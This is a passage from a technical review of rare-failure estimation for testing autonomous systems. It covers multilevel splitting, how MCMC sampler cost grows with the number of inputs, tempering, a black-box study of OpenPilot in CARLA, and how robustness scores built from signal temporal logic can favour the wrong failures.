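The formula holds because the upper average has expected value equal to the integral of √(g_(k−1) g_k) divided by Z_(k−1), and the lower average has expected value equal to the same integral divided by Z_k. The integral cancels in their ratio, leaving Z_k/Z_(k−1). With tilted densities, √(g_k/g_(k−1)) is exp(−(β_k − β_(k−1)) r⁺/2). The tester already has r for every sample, so computing the square roots needs no further simulation.

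The accuracy depends on how much the two densities overlap. Normalise both, multiply them at each point, take the square root and integrate. The result, G, is 1 if the densities are identical and 0 if they have no point in common. For N independent samples from each density, Sinha and colleagues show that the relative variance of the estimated ratio is about

(2/N) × (1/G² − 1).

With N = 1,000, the error is 2% for an overlap of 0.9, 8% for 0.5, and 44% for 0.1. When the overlap is small, few samples from either density fall where the other has most of its probability, so a few samples dominate each average, as with importance weights. Using enough intermediate densities between p(x) and the failure distribution avoids this by ensuring that neighbouring densities overlap substantially.

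Sinha and colleagues set the spacing automatically by raising β until the average weight of the current samples falls to a chosen value (0.3 in their experiments). A simple numerical search finds this β without running the simulator.

A tilt can be more accurate than a hard threshold for the same number of samples. If the current runs' distances from failure follow an exponential distribution, a threshold that keeps 30% of the runs contributes 2.33/N to the relative variance. A tilt that reduces the normalising constant by the same factor gives neighbouring densities an overlap of 0.84 and contributes 0.82/N. Consecutive ratios share samples, which adds about 0.45/N, so the total is about 1.27/N, a little over half the threshold's. The tilt also gives gradient-based samplers a gradient to use, whereas a hard threshold is flat on both sides.

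### What rarer failures cost

Sinha and colleagues count N(1 + KT) simulations, made up of N initial runs and then T steps for each of N chains at each of K levels. Their runs on the two-corner problem used N = 1,000, K = 11 and T = 10, which gives 111,000 simulations.

The number of levels grows with the logarithm of 1/p, because each level divides the remaining probability by the same factor. Each extra level adds NT simulations and contributes its own error to the estimate of p. The relative mean-square error multiplied by the number of simulations therefore grows as the square of log p, whereas for direct Monte Carlo it grows as 1/p.

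The following table gives the resulting number of simulations that splitting needs for a 10% error, with a share of 0.1 and ten MCMC steps per level.

| Failure probability | Direct Monte Carlo | Splitting, independent samples | Splitting, variance quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 9,900 | 20,000 | 79,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 100,000 | 57,000 | 230,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 million | 110,000 | 450,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 million | 280,000 | 1.1 million |
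| 10⁻⁹ | 100 billion | 660,000 | 2.6 million |

Splitting isn't worth the extra effort over direct Monte Carlo for failures more common than about one in a thousand. At one in a million, it is much more efficient, even with strongly correlated chains. At one in a billion, direct Monte Carlo is infeasible for most simulators.

The law assumes that N is large and that the chains are well mixed. The tester can increase N by doing more runs. Good mixing requires T to be large enough for each copy to become nearly independent of its parent, and nobody knows beforehand how large that is. The table also uses T = 10 throughout, although a chain may need more steps as the thresholds tighten and the region it explores becomes narrower or more awkwardly shaped.

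Sinha and colleagues' own results show that the error of splitting can be much larger than the formula for independent samples predicts. On the two-corner problem, the relative mean-square error over ten trials was 0.016, close to the predicted 0.014. On a simulated car that must climb a hill, it was 0.54, about 40 times the predicted 0.013. The car problem has only two random inputs, so high dimension can't explain the error. Sinha and colleagues attribute it to poor mixing in a failure region with an extremely irregular shape.

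They also report that splitting did worse there than direct Monte Carlo, though this is less certain. Direct Monte Carlo scored 0.24, but its theoretical value with 1.6 expected failures per trial is 0.62, and ten trials are too few to show which method is better. Either way, splitting had lost its advantage.

Poor mixing is also hard to notice. Sinha and colleagues give a formula for estimating the error from a single run of their algorithm, but its derivation assumes that the chains mix well. If the chains barely moved, the estimated error would be too small. A better check is to repeat the whole procedure several times from fresh random samples and compare the results, though all the repetitions can still miss the same failures.

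### OpenPilot as a black box

Norden and colleagues applied splitting to a complete commercial product, Comma AI's OpenPilot, which steers a car and controls its speed on the highway. OpenPilot uses neural networks to interpret the camera image and a planner to decide what to do. The researchers ran it as a black box in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The sampler chose the random inputs and got back a single number.

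Each simulation put six cars on about a kilometre of highway for at most ten seconds. It had 426 random inputs, all drawn at the start:

- 4 for the weather and the height of the sun
- 18 for the starting positions and speeds of the six cars
- 404 for the behaviour of the other five drivers

The 404 numbers in the last group were the final-layer weights of a neural network that controlled the other cars. The network had been trained to imitate recorded human drivers. Varying the weights made the traffic more or less aggressive, within limits learned from data.

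The researchers measured robustness as the shortest *time to collision* during the run, the time until two cars would touch if both kept their current velocity. A run failed if this value was below 0.1 seconds, so the failures include some very near misses.

They ran adaptive multilevel splitting seven times with 450 initial samples each and compared it with direct Monte Carlo on an equal number of simulations. They used about 160,000 direct Monte Carlo runs as a reference. They don't report the share discarded, the number of MCMC steps or the total number of simulations per run, but they mention roughly 40,000 simulated miles for the whole comparison. At 200 metres per run, that would be around 320,000 simulations, half of them for the reference.

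About one simulation in 10,000 failed. The cars travelled at about 20 metres per second, so this corresponds to the one failure per 1,250 miles mentioned earlier. The reference value is based on only about 16 failures, so its error is around 25%.

Splitting reduced the variance by a factor of up to ten compared with direct Monte Carlo. The table above gives a factor of nine for a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ with independent samples, so the gain is about as large as one could hope for, though the unreported settings make the comparison loose. Direct Monte Carlo was more efficient for events more common than one in a thousand, which is consistent with the table.

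The paper's main claim is a saving of two orders of magnitude, which came from combining splitting with importance sampling rather than from splitting alone. The researchers trained a generative model on the failures that splitting had found and used it as the importance-sampling proposal. The resulting estimate had a variance about 100 times lower than direct Monte Carlo, even after they gave direct Monte Carlo extra runs to account for the splitting stage.

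The failure samples fell into four groups, combining bright sun or rain with low or high relative speed. The median failure in rain was twice as likely as the median failure in sun. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera. The vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planner made poor use of that uncertainty and accelerated into the car. Neither component failed outright, so testing each one alone would have missed the problem.

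The simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use to detect other vehicles, and the researchers left out the system that monitors the driver's attention. Some of the simulated crashes might not happen on the road, so the failure rate is a limited guide to how often real cars would fail.

This study is the other paper that Delecki and colleagues cite when they call MCMC feasible only in low dimensions, yet it has 426 inputs, which is a lot by most standards. However, weather and relative speed largely separated the failures, so the sampler may have had to find the right values for only a few inputs.

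### Splitting without Markov chains

If a simulator can save its state and resume from it, the tester can use an older kind of splitting. When a run crosses a threshold, the tester saves the state and restarts several copies from it with fresh random numbers. This resembles the forward half of the shooting move, but has no acceptance test and no step size to tune.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (López, 2026) applies this to a simulated communication network, which fails if the delay rises above a limit and stays there for five seconds. López fixed the thresholds in advance to match stages that an operator would recognise: delay begins to build, delay reaches the limit, half the recovery time has passed, and the network has failed to recover. Each share is then informative by itself. For example, if most networks that reach the delay limit also fail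 to recover, the operator should work on recovery before prevention.

Both methods were limited to 5 million simulated time steps. Direct Monte Carlo used these for 4,167 complete runs, so its smallest possible nonzero estimate was 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Splitting did better for failures rarer than about one in a thousand, the same crossover as in the OpenPilot study.

In the longer follow-up paper, López and Azarbahram suggest that splitting can estimate probabilities down to at least 10⁻⁸ on this budget. That figure is the smallest probability the method could report and is little guide to its accuracy. They aimed for 20 successful crossings at each of four levels, which by their formulas allows a relative error of up to about 45% and an upward bias of up to 20%. This is accurate enough to decide whether a failure probability is nearer to 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶.

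They also replaced the simulator with a diffusion model trained on 20,000 of its runs. The model takes a stretch of recent delays and generates a random continuation, so it can restart from a saved point, as splitting requires. Its failure estimates were close to those from the original simulator, and splitting again reached rarer failures than direct Monte Carlo.

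## How the cost grows with the number of random inputs and with separate failure regions

The tables in the previous section are based on ten MCMC steps per level. Whether ten are enough depends on how quickly a chain moves among the runs that pass the threshold. A large number of random inputs can slow the chain down, which is the usual complaint about MCMC. A failure region made of separate pieces can trap the chain in one piece, even when a run has only two inputs.

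### Where 1,200 inputs come from

Delecki and colleagues tested four systems, with dimension d from 20 to 1,200, in the paper where they call MCMC feasible only in low dimensions. The pendulum had 20 random inputs, all torques. An aircraft collision-avoidance system had 40, one at each of 40 steps, and a car approaching a pedestrian had 500, five at each of 100 steps. An F-16 ground-collision test had 1,200 noisy observations, six at each of 200 steps. Failures were about equally rare in all four systems, between 2 and 7 in 100,000.

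The value of d is partly a modelling choice. If the engineers halved the F-16's time step and drew fresh noise at each new step, d would double to 2,400. With the noise rescaled to keep its cumulative effect the same, the aircraft would still hit the ground in much the same ways. If a sampler then needed twice as many simulations, the increase would come from the finer time step rather than from a harder problem.

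### Why a random walk must take shorter steps

The random walk's probability test compares each noisy candidate x′ = x + bz with the current run x. For standard normal inputs, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

log [p(x′)/p(x)] = −b(x_1 z_1 + … + x_d z_d) − b²(z_1² + … + z_d²)/2.

The first sum averages zero and has a spread of about b√d. The second is never positive and stays close to −b²d/2. If b is fixed, the second sum outgrows the first as inputs are added, and nearly every candidate becomes far less probable than the current run. With b = 0.3, about 51% of candidates pass the probability test when there are 20 inputs, but only 0.3% pass when there are 400. With the F-16's 1,200 inputs, about one in four million would pass.

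To keep the pass rate steady, the tester has to hold b²d constant, so b must shrink as 1/√d. *Optimal scaling of random walk Metropolis algorithms with discontinuous target densities* (Neal, Roberts and Yuen, 2012) summarises the classical analysis of this scaling. For standard normal inputs and b = ℓ/√d, the acceptance rate tends to 2Φ(−ℓ/2) as d grows, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The chain moves fastest at ℓ = 2.38, where it accepts 23.4% of candidates. That gives b = 0.53 for 20 inputs and 0.069 for 1,200.

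A random walk with steps of size 1/√d needs about d steps to cover a fixed distance, because distance grows as the square root of the number of steps. The classical formulas imply that the correlation between an input and its starting value falls to 37% after about 1.5d steps, which is 30 steps for the short pendulum run and 1,800 for the F-16. If the tester simulates only the candidates that pass the probability test, the F-16 needs about 420 simulations and the pendulum about 7, so the ratio is still 60.

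Samplers that use gradients scale better. A *Langevin move* shifts the random step toward higher log density. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) gives the current point a random momentum and follows the resulting path through many short steps, computing a new gradient at each. Beskos, Pillai and colleagues (2010) proved the scaling result for HMC in *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm* and compared it with the older results.

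| Sampler | Steps needed grow as | Increase when d rises 100-fold | Best acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | d | 100 | 23.4% |
| Langevin | d^(1/3) | 4.6 | 57.4% |
| HMC | d^(1/4) | 3.2 | 65.1% |

The exponents come from the error that each input contributes to the log acceptance ratio. With steps of length ε, a random walk has an error of order ε per input. The variance over d inputs is then of order dε², so ε must shrink as d^(−1/2). The Langevin push cancels most of this error and leaves a term of order ε³. Keeping the variance dε⁶ constant requires ε to shrink only as d^(−1/6), but the chain still wanders at random, so it needs 1/ε², or d^(1/3), steps. HMC accumulates an error of order ε² per input along its whole path, so ε shrinks as d^(−1/4). Because it travels in one direction, it needs only 1/ε, or d^(1/4), steps.

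The theorems assume that the target density is a product of d identical, independent factors, that each factor is very smooth (the older proofs use seven derivatives), and that the chain has already reached its target distribution. They also hold in the limit of large d, which is the least restrictive of these conditions. Neal and colleagues cite simulations in which the 23.4% rule was already close to optimal with ten inputs.

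The starting point matters more. A Langevin chain that starts at the peak of a normal density needs a step size that shrinks as d^(−1/4) instead of d^(−1/6), which raises the number of steps to the order of √d. A tester who starts a chain from the most likely failure also starts it at an atypical point.

Chewi, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal dimension dependence of the Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm*, object that the d^(1/3) result needs stringent assumptions. They studied a broader class of smooth densities with a single peak. *On Mixing Times of Metropolized Algorithm With Optimization Step (MAO)* (2021) reports their finding that, for this class and a good starting point, the number of steps a Langevin sampler needs grows as √d. A hundredfold rise in d would then multiply the number of steps by 10 instead of 4.6.

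A failure distribution violates most of these assumptions. Its density drops to zero at the failure boundary, conditioning on failure makes the inputs depend on each other, and it may have several peaks. The exponents show how the samplers rank on an easy problem, but they aren't a reliable guide to how much computation a real one needs.

### Sharp boundaries

The drop to zero looks like the most serious violation, because the known result for densities with sharp edges is much worse. Neal and colleagues analysed a random walk whose target is a product of d densities, each zero outside the interval from 0 to 1. The chain therefore stays inside a d-dimensional cube and rejects any candidate outside it.

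Suppose the density is uniform inside the unit cube and the walk changes each input by a random amount between −σ and σ. A given input lies within σ of one of its two limits with probability 2σ, and from there it leaves the interval a quarter of the time on average. All d inputs therefore stay inside, and the step is accepted, with probability of about exp(−dσ/2). To keep this probability from falling toward zero as d grows, σ must shrink as 1/d. The best choice is σ = 4/d, which gives an acceptance rate of e^(−2), or 13.5%. Crossing the cube then takes about d² steps, so a hundredfold rise in d multiplies the number of steps by 10,000.

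A single failure boundary r(x) = 0 can remain one surface however many inputs the run has, whereas the cube gains two faces, and so more ways to leave, with each added input. A random step with noise b on each input has a total length of about b√d, but it moves only about b in any one fixed direction, such as perpendicular to a flat boundary. The chance of stepping over that boundary therefore doesn't depend on d. Neal and colleagues point to earlier work on targets with a spherical constraint, which also have a sharp edge. For those targets, the step shrinks as 1/√d and the best acceptance rate is 23.4%, as for smooth densities.

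The d² result does matter when the disturbances have hard limits. If a falsifier pushes 100 bounded inputs to their limits, the chain starts in a corner of the cube, and a random walk proposes a point inside the cube less than once in 10³⁰ attempts. Generating each bounded input from a standard normal number, as described earlier, removes the cube's faces. Changing fewer inputs at a time also helps. Neal and colleagues found that a walk that updates a tenth of the inputs at each step, with correspondingly longer steps, explores the cube ten times as fast as one that updates them all.

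### When extra inputs cost nothing

The random walk slows down as d grows, even when no boundary is near, because of the probability test. The autoregressive move always passes that test when the inputs are Gaussian, and for many systems this removes the dependence on d.

Suppose robustness depends on the disturbance trajectory only through k weighted sums of the inputs. Choose the weights so that the sums are independent standard normal variables under p(x), and write them as a short list u. The autoregressive move changes these sums by the same rule as it changes the inputs:

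u′ = √(1 − b²) u + b × (k fresh standard normal numbers).

The chain accepts x′ if u′ corresponds to failure. Neither the rule nor the test depends on d, so the k sums follow exactly the same Markov chain whether the run has 20 inputs or 1,200. The smallest k for which this holds is the system's *effective dimension*.

In a simplified model, a pendulum falls when the sum of its d torques, divided by √d, is at least 3.75. For every d, the effective dimension is one, the failure probability is 8.8 × 10⁻⁵, and 54% of the autoregressive candidates fail when b = 0.3. Adding torques therefore doesn't make failures harder to sample, even though each torque contributes less. In a typical failure, each torque is shifted in the harmful direction by 0.89 standard deviations when there are 20 torques and by only 0.12 when there are 1,200.

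Cotter and colleagues observed the same behaviour in a harder problem, reconstructing a fluid's initial velocity from later measurements. They represented the velocity on finer and finer grids, so d grew while the physics stayed the same. The random walk needed smaller steps on each finer grid to keep its acceptance rate, but the autoregressive move could use the same step size on every grid. Their analysis covers targets that weight p(x) by a positive function. This includes a smoothed failure boundary but not a hard one, which the argument with weighted sums covers.

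Structural engineers reached a similar solution. In *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation*, Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues (2015) split each Metropolis-Hastings step into a probability test and a failure test, and show that the probability test causes the high rejection rate in high dimensions. Au and Beck's original subset simulation avoided this by testing each input separately. With b = 0.3, each input passes its own test about 90% of the time, so roughly 1,090 of the F-16's 1,200 inputs would change before the simulator ran once. Papaioannou and colleagues replace these separate tests with the simpler autoregressive move, which draws each new input from its normal distribution given the old one. They also propose a version that adjusts the step size during the run, and report that it is more accurate without extra simulations.

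Even an ordinary random walk can benefit from the split. The tester lets it take several hundred steps that check only the probability, which takes almost no computation, and simulates only the endpoint. The whole block of steps is a valid proposal that preserves p(x). As d grows, the walk needs more of these steps but the same number of simulations.

### Same number of inputs, different shape

No real controller depends on exactly one weighted sum, and some failures depend on every input at once. An example is a fault monitor that reads a sensor 200 times and raises an alarm when any reading is off by more than two standard deviations. The system fails if all 200 readings stay within that limit and the fault goes unnoticed. The probability of this is 0.9545²⁰⁰, or 9.0 × 10⁻⁵, almost the same as the failure probability of the crude pendulum with 200 torques.

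With b = 0.3, the autoregressive chain accepts 54% of its candidates for the pendulum and 6.5% for the monitor. The monitor's rate is lower because a candidate has to satisfy 200 conditions at once, and a failing run usually has several readings near the limit. The best step size for the monitor is about 0.22, which gives an acceptance rate near 14%, close to the best rate for the cube. With each system at its best step size, an extra input with no influence on failure would lose most of its correlation with its starting value in about 26 steps for the pendulum and about 300 for the monitor. The monitor therefore takes more than ten times as many steps to explore, although the two systems have the same number of inputs and nearly the same failure probability.

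Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, use the geometry of Gaussian space to explain why several standard methods have difficulty with such problems. The squares of 1,200 standard normal inputs add up to about 1,200, so nearly every run lies between 33 and 36 units from the origin, even though the density is highest at the origin itself.

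As a result, the most likely single failure can be a poor guide to failures in general. Suppose a system with 1,200 random inputs fails if one weighted sum of them reaches 4, or if the noise is so strong overall that the run lies more than 37 units from the origin. The most likely failure is of the first kind. It lies only 4 units from the origin, and its density is nearly 300 orders of magnitude higher than that of any failure beyond 37 units. But the first kind has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the second 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, so about 94% of failures are of the second kind, because the region far from the origin has much more volume. A chain that starts from the most likely failure would begin among the rarer kind and could take thousands of steps to leave it.

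A building in an earthquake falls between the pendulum and the monitor. If the ground gives the building a new random push every 0.02 seconds for 30 seconds, the run has 1,500 inputs. If the building responds linearly, its sway at any one moment is a weighted sum of the earlier pushes, so failure at that moment has an effective dimension of one. But the building fails if the sway exceeds its limit at any moment during the run, so failure depends on many such sums. The sums for neighbouring moments are nearly identical, while those for moments many seconds apart are almost unrelated. The failures therefore form a chain of overlapping regions. Each region is easy to explore, but moving from one end of the chain to the other is slow.

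*Application of subset simulation methods to reliability benchmark problems* compares three versions of subset simulation, one based on MCMC, one that splits trajectories in time and one that combines them, and finds all three effective in high dimensions. *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004) finds that some procedures that perform well with few variables become impractical with many, while certain Monte Carlo methods can handle high-dimensional problems.

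These results make a blanket restriction to low dimensions hard to defend, but they don't show whether driving software or an autopilot behaves more like the pendulum or the monitor. The tester can get some idea from the failures already found. In 1,000 independent failures of a pendulum with 1,200 torques, the average disturbance would be shifted by about 4 units in one direction, against about 1 unit of sampling noise. If the failures differ from ordinary runs in only a few such directions, the large d is probably harmless. A failure like the monitor's would not shift the average in this way, because its readings are too high as often as they are too low.

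### Two regions and one chain

In the two-corner example with b = 0.3, a chain in the right corner needs a jump of about 20 proposal standard deviations to reach the left corner, and the probability of such a jump is below 10⁻⁸⁸. The example has only two inputs, so reducing the number of inputs can't solve this problem.

Adding random inputs can make the gap between failure regions look smaller than it is. If the crude pendulum can fall either way, the weighted sum has to change from 3.75 to −3.75 to get from one failure region to the other. With 1,200 torques, each has to change by only about 0.2 standard deviations, but they all have to change in the same direction, and every run along the way is safe.

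Testers usually respond by running many chains from different starting points. In the 2023 paper, Delecki and colleagues ran 10 chains of 1,000 samples for the pendulum and 20 chains for the car and pedestrian, and advised using more chains for problems with more inputs or more failure modes. With enough varied starting points, some chains will end up in each region, so the tester learns about both kinds of failure instead of the one that a single chain would find.

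The chains don't show how common each kind of failure is. For example, suppose the left corner starts at −3.5 instead of −3. A failure on the right then requires x1 to be at least 3, which has probability 0.00135, and a failure on the left requires x1 to be at most −3.5, which has probability 0.00023. The condition on x2 is the same for both, so about 85% of real failures are on the right and 15% on the left.

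If half of the chains start in each corner, every chain samples its own corner correctly but never leaves it. The pooled samples are then split 50 to 50, which makes the failures on the left appear more than three times as common as they are. Longer chains keep the same split, and additional chains reproduce whatever split their starting points had. Comparing the chains would show that their x1 values differ, but not how much weight each group should get. An engineer who uses the pooled samples to decide which fault to fix first could easily choose the wrong one.

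### How levels restore the weights

Multilevel splitting can sample separate failure regions in the right proportions without any chain crossing the gap between them. It starts from independent draws from p(x), which land on both sides of the gap in the correct proportion. As the threshold falls, it keeps and copies the runs that pass, and the side with more of these runs receives more copies.

For the corners at 3 and −3.5, a run has robustness L or less when x2 is at least 3 − L and x1 is either at least 3 − L or at most −(3.5 − L). The normal distribution then gives the correct split at each threshold:

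| Threshold on r | Share of runs on the right |
|---|---|
| 3 | 62% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 1 | 79% |
| 0 (failure) | 85% |

The gap is already hard to cross at a threshold of 2, but this doesn't matter because fewer of the runs on the left pass each new threshold, and the change in their number provides the information that isolated chains lack.

The smooth version replaces this selection with weights. *Sequential importance sampling for structural reliability* (Papaioannou, Straub and Papadimitriou) moves samples gradually from the original distribution to the failure distribution and reweights them at every stage. With the tilted densities from the previous section, raising β by a small amount Δ multiplies a sample's weight by exp(−Δr⁺), so the side further from failure loses weight.

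Both versions depend on the size of the population. With 1,000 runs and a kept share of 0.1, the algorithm keeps only 100 runs at each threshold, about 15 to 35 of them on the left. The random variation in these counts accumulates from level to level. Even with perfect mixing within each corner, one execution of the algorithm would estimate the left share at 15%, give or take about 7 percentage points.

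A less common region can disappear completely. If its correct share at some level is 1%, one of 100 survivors is expected to fall there, and the probability that none does is about 37%. Once the last run in a region is gone, later chains cannot return to it. To keep the probability of losing a region below 1% per level, a tester needs about five expected survivors in it, which means 5,000 runs per level for a region with a 1% share.

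The algorithm is most likely to miss a failure region when robustness stays high until a run is close to failure. Suppose that, in the earlier example with symmetric corners at 3 and −3, robustness rises three times as steeply on the left, so that a run one unit short of failure there scores 3 instead of 1. The failure region is unchanged, and half of all failures are still on the left. But the first threshold is now about 2.5, and on average only 0.24 of 1,000 initial runs pass it on the left. In about 79% of repetitions none does, and the algorithm then finds only one failure mode and estimates about half the true failure probability.

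In the other 21%, a run on the left happens to survive and its descendants multiply, and the estimate averages nearly three times the true value. The estimator is still almost unbiased because the low and high errors cancel over many repetitions. But a tester who runs it once will most likely get half the true value, and so will one who runs it five times and gets the same result each time.

### Tempering

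*Parallel tempering* runs one chain for each tilted density at the same time and lets them exchange positions. The chain with β = 0 samples p(x) and moves freely between left and right, while the chain with the highest β stays in or near the failure region. Suppose the chain with β_j is at x and the chain with β_k is at y. The algorithm swaps the two positions with probability

min(1, exp[(β_j − β_k)(r⁺(x) − r⁺(y))]).

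This is the Metropolis-Hastings rule applied to the pair, so each chain keeps its own target distribution. If the chain with the higher β holds the run further from failure, the swap always happens. Swapping needs no new simulation because both robustness values are already known.

A position can therefore move down from the highest β to zero, cross to the other side as an ordinary safe run, and move back up to the highest β in the other corner. Over time, the chain with the highest β visits both corners in the correct proportion, wherever it started. Unlike splitting, tempering can also recover a region it has lost.

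A position moves up and down the ladder more or less at random, so with K rungs a round trip takes on the order of K² swaps, and all the chains need new simulations in the meantime. Tempering could also miss the steep left corner. At moderate β the runs near that corner have very little weight, so few positions start the climb on that side. The algorithm would eventually find the correct proportions, but that could take longer than is practical.

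### Putting the factors together

The total computing time of a splitting run is roughly the number of levels times the MCMC steps per level times the number of samples times the time for one simulation. The number of levels depends on how rare failure is. The number of samples depends on the accuracy required and on the rarest region the tester wants to keep. The number of steps per level depends on the dimension, or on the shape of the failure region if the sampler is insensitive to dimension.

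The following example shows how much the number of steps matters. It uses the original two-corner probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, with 1,000 samples and five thresholds, and assumes that ten steps per level are enough with 20 inputs. The table scales those ten steps to 1,200 inputs and uses 0.04 seconds per simulation, about as long as one F-16 run took in the diffusion paper by Delecki and colleagues.

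| Growth of steps with d | Steps per level at d = 1,200 | Simulations | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (autoregressive, few directions) | 10 | 51,000 | 35 minutes |
| d^(1/4) (HMC) | 28 | 141,000 | 1.6 hours |
| d^(1/3) (Langevin) | 39 | 196,000 | 2.2 hours |
| d (random walk) | 600 | 3.0 million | 34 hours |
| d² (random walk in a cube) | 36,000 | 180 million | 85 days |

The nearly 6 million simulations that direct Monte Carlo needs for the same 22% error would take 2.8 days. The plain random walk has lost nearly all of its advantage over direct Monte Carlo, and a walk with the full d² penalty is 30 times worse. The times for HMC and Langevin moves are underestimates, because a simulation that also returns a gradient takes longer than one that doesn't.

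If a simulation takes a minute, the autoregressive chain needs 35 days on one core and the random walk needs 5.7 years. Extra cores help splitting less than they help direct Monte Carlo, because the 1,000 chains in a level can run in parallel but each step in a chain has to wait for the one before it. With 1,000 cores, the autoregressive chain would finish in 51 minutes, the random walk in about two days and direct Monte Carlo in about four days.

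The tester can also save simulations by keeping every state that the chains visit instead of only the last. Papaioannou and colleagues describe subset simulation in this form. The 100 survivors of each level start chains of ten states each, so a level costs 900 new simulations and the whole estimate 5,500 instead of 51,000. Correlation within the chains multiplies the variance of each level's estimate by 1 + γ, where

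γ = 2 × [0.9ρ_1 + 0.8ρ_2 + … + 0.1ρ_9]

and ρ_k is the correlation, k steps apart, between indicators of whether a state passes the next threshold. If the chains never move, γ is 9 and 1,000 states are worth 100. With γ = 3, the error is about 40%, and reducing it to 22% would take about 19,000 simulations, still well below 51,000. Papaioannou and colleagues warn that the formula usually understates the true error, because it treats the estimates at different levels as independent.

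## What the tester must know about the system beforehand

Delecki and colleagues also object that MCMC may need domain knowledge to perform well, but they don't specify what kind. The tester may have to supply five things before a chain can sample failures.

| What the tester supplies | Usual source | Effect of getting it wrong | Can software supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance distribution: how likely each sequence of inputs is | Recorded data, sensor specifications, expert judgement | The failure probability describes a different environment | Partly, by fitting it to data |
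| Robustness function: how far a run stayed from failure | The engineers who write the safety requirement | The samples stop progressing or collect around the wrong failures | Partly, by computing it from a formal requirement |
| Proposal: how the chain changes a run | The designer of the sampler | The chain explores slowly and misses failure modes | Mostly |
| First failing run | An expert or a falsifier | The chain starts among unusual failures or stays in one failure mode | Yes, and splitting doesn't need one |
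| Thresholds or smoothing width | The tester | Too few runs survive a level, or the algorithm wastes simulations | Yes |

Every estimator, including direct Monte Carlo, needs the disturbance distribution. Most adaptive methods also need a graded robustness function, which distinguishes a near miss from a pass by a wide margin. Those that need one include the cross-entropy method and the sampler that Delecki and colleagues propose as an alternative to MCMC. The only requirements specific to MCMC are hand-made proposals and starting failures.

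### The disturbance distribution

An error in the assumed disturbance distribution causes an error in the estimated failure probability, whichever method the tester uses. The simplified pendulum from the previous section falls when the scaled sum of its torques reaches 3.75, which has probability 8.8 × 10⁻⁵. If the real torques have a standard deviation 10% larger than the tester assumed, the probability is 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, almost four times as high. Wrongly assuming that the torques are independent can cause a similar error. If each torque has a correlation of just 0.1 with the one before it, successive pushes tend to reinforce each other and the probability again rises almost fourfold. More simulations won't reveal either error, because the simulator draws its noise from the assumed distribution.

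If the tester has recordings, software can learn the noise distribution from them. Scher and colleagues train a *normalising flow*, a neural network that converts standard normal numbers into samples from a more complicated noise distribution, so the sampler can work with the normal numbers. They also weight each sample by how much the network stretches space at that point. This looks like a mistake, because the converted samples already follow the noise distribution and the weights distort it.

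### From a written requirement to a number

Suppose the robustness is 0 for a crash and 1 for any other run. Splitting simulates 1,000 runs and looks for a threshold that the most dangerous 100 pass. If nothing crashed, all the runs tie at 1, so the threshold is 1 and every run passes, and the same happens at the next level. The algorithm has no more guidance than direct Monte Carlo until a crash happens by chance. With distance to collision as the score, a run that misses by 2 metres ranks as more dangerous than one that misses by 50, and small changes to it are more likely to produce a crash.

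Some systems return only a pass or a fail. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, 2023) tested a neural network that either detects a runway in a camera image or doesn't. They described each image by two numbers, the aircraft's glide slope angle and its distance from the runway. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the probability of a missed detection at untested points, which gives a graded score that the detector doesn't provide. The tester must still supply the disturbance distribution, and the model's predictions rely on similar inputs producing similar results.

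For requirements with several parts, engineers often use *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for describing how measurements should behave over time. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. With h and v for the two separations, the requirement is

always not (h < 500 and v < 100).

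Fixed rules turn this into a score. Each comparison becomes a margin, such as 500 − h. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum. The result is

r = minimum over time of max(h − 500, v − 100).

Suppose the aircraft are first 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically, then 600 and 80, and finally 450 and 130. The three maxima are 1,500, 100 and 30 feet, so r = 30 feet and the run is safe. If the final vertical separation were 90 feet, r would be −10 feet and the run would fail.

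The score depends on the units. If the tester divides each margin by its limit, the three maxima become 3, 0.2 and 0.3, and the closest call is the second moment instead of the third. The same runs fail under both scores, but the safe runs can rank differently. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate the robustness. Rescaling them requires knowing their ranges, which the tester may not know in advance.

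### When the ranking favours the wrong failures

A splitting algorithm uses the order of the safe runs to decide where to search. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, constructed examples in which a plausible-looking score leads it to the wrong failures. (The 2019 journal version adds the subtitle *Counterexamples*.) The simplest has two standard normal inputs, and its robustness is the smaller of two terms:

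- r1 = 0.85 − 0.1 x1 up to x1 = 3.5, and 4 − x1 beyond it
- r2 = 2.3 − x2 up to x2 = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1 x2 beyond it

A run fails if x1 reaches 4 or x2 reaches 5. The first event has probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and the second 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so x1 causes about 99% of failures. Among ordinary runs, however, r2 falls ten times as fast as r1. A run with x2 = 2 looks more dangerous than one with x1 = 3.5 because it has a lower score (0.3 rather than 0.5), but x2 would have to rise by 3 to cause a failure, while x1 would have to rise by only 0.5.

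If the algorithm keeps a tenth of the runs at each level, the normal distribution gives these ideal thresholds:

| Threshold on r | Probability of getting this far | Share of these runs that pass because of x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.685 | 0.1 | 49% |
| 0.267 | 0.01 | 0.9% |
| 0.189 | 0.001 | 7% |
| 0.111 | 0.0001 | 50% |
| 0 (failure) | 0.000032 | 99% |

Runs on the x1 side lead to nearly all the failures but make up less than 1% of the survivors at the second threshold. With 500 runs per level, 50 survive, and on average only 0.47 of them are on the x1 side. If the samples were independent, the algorithm would have no survivors on that side in about 62% of executions.

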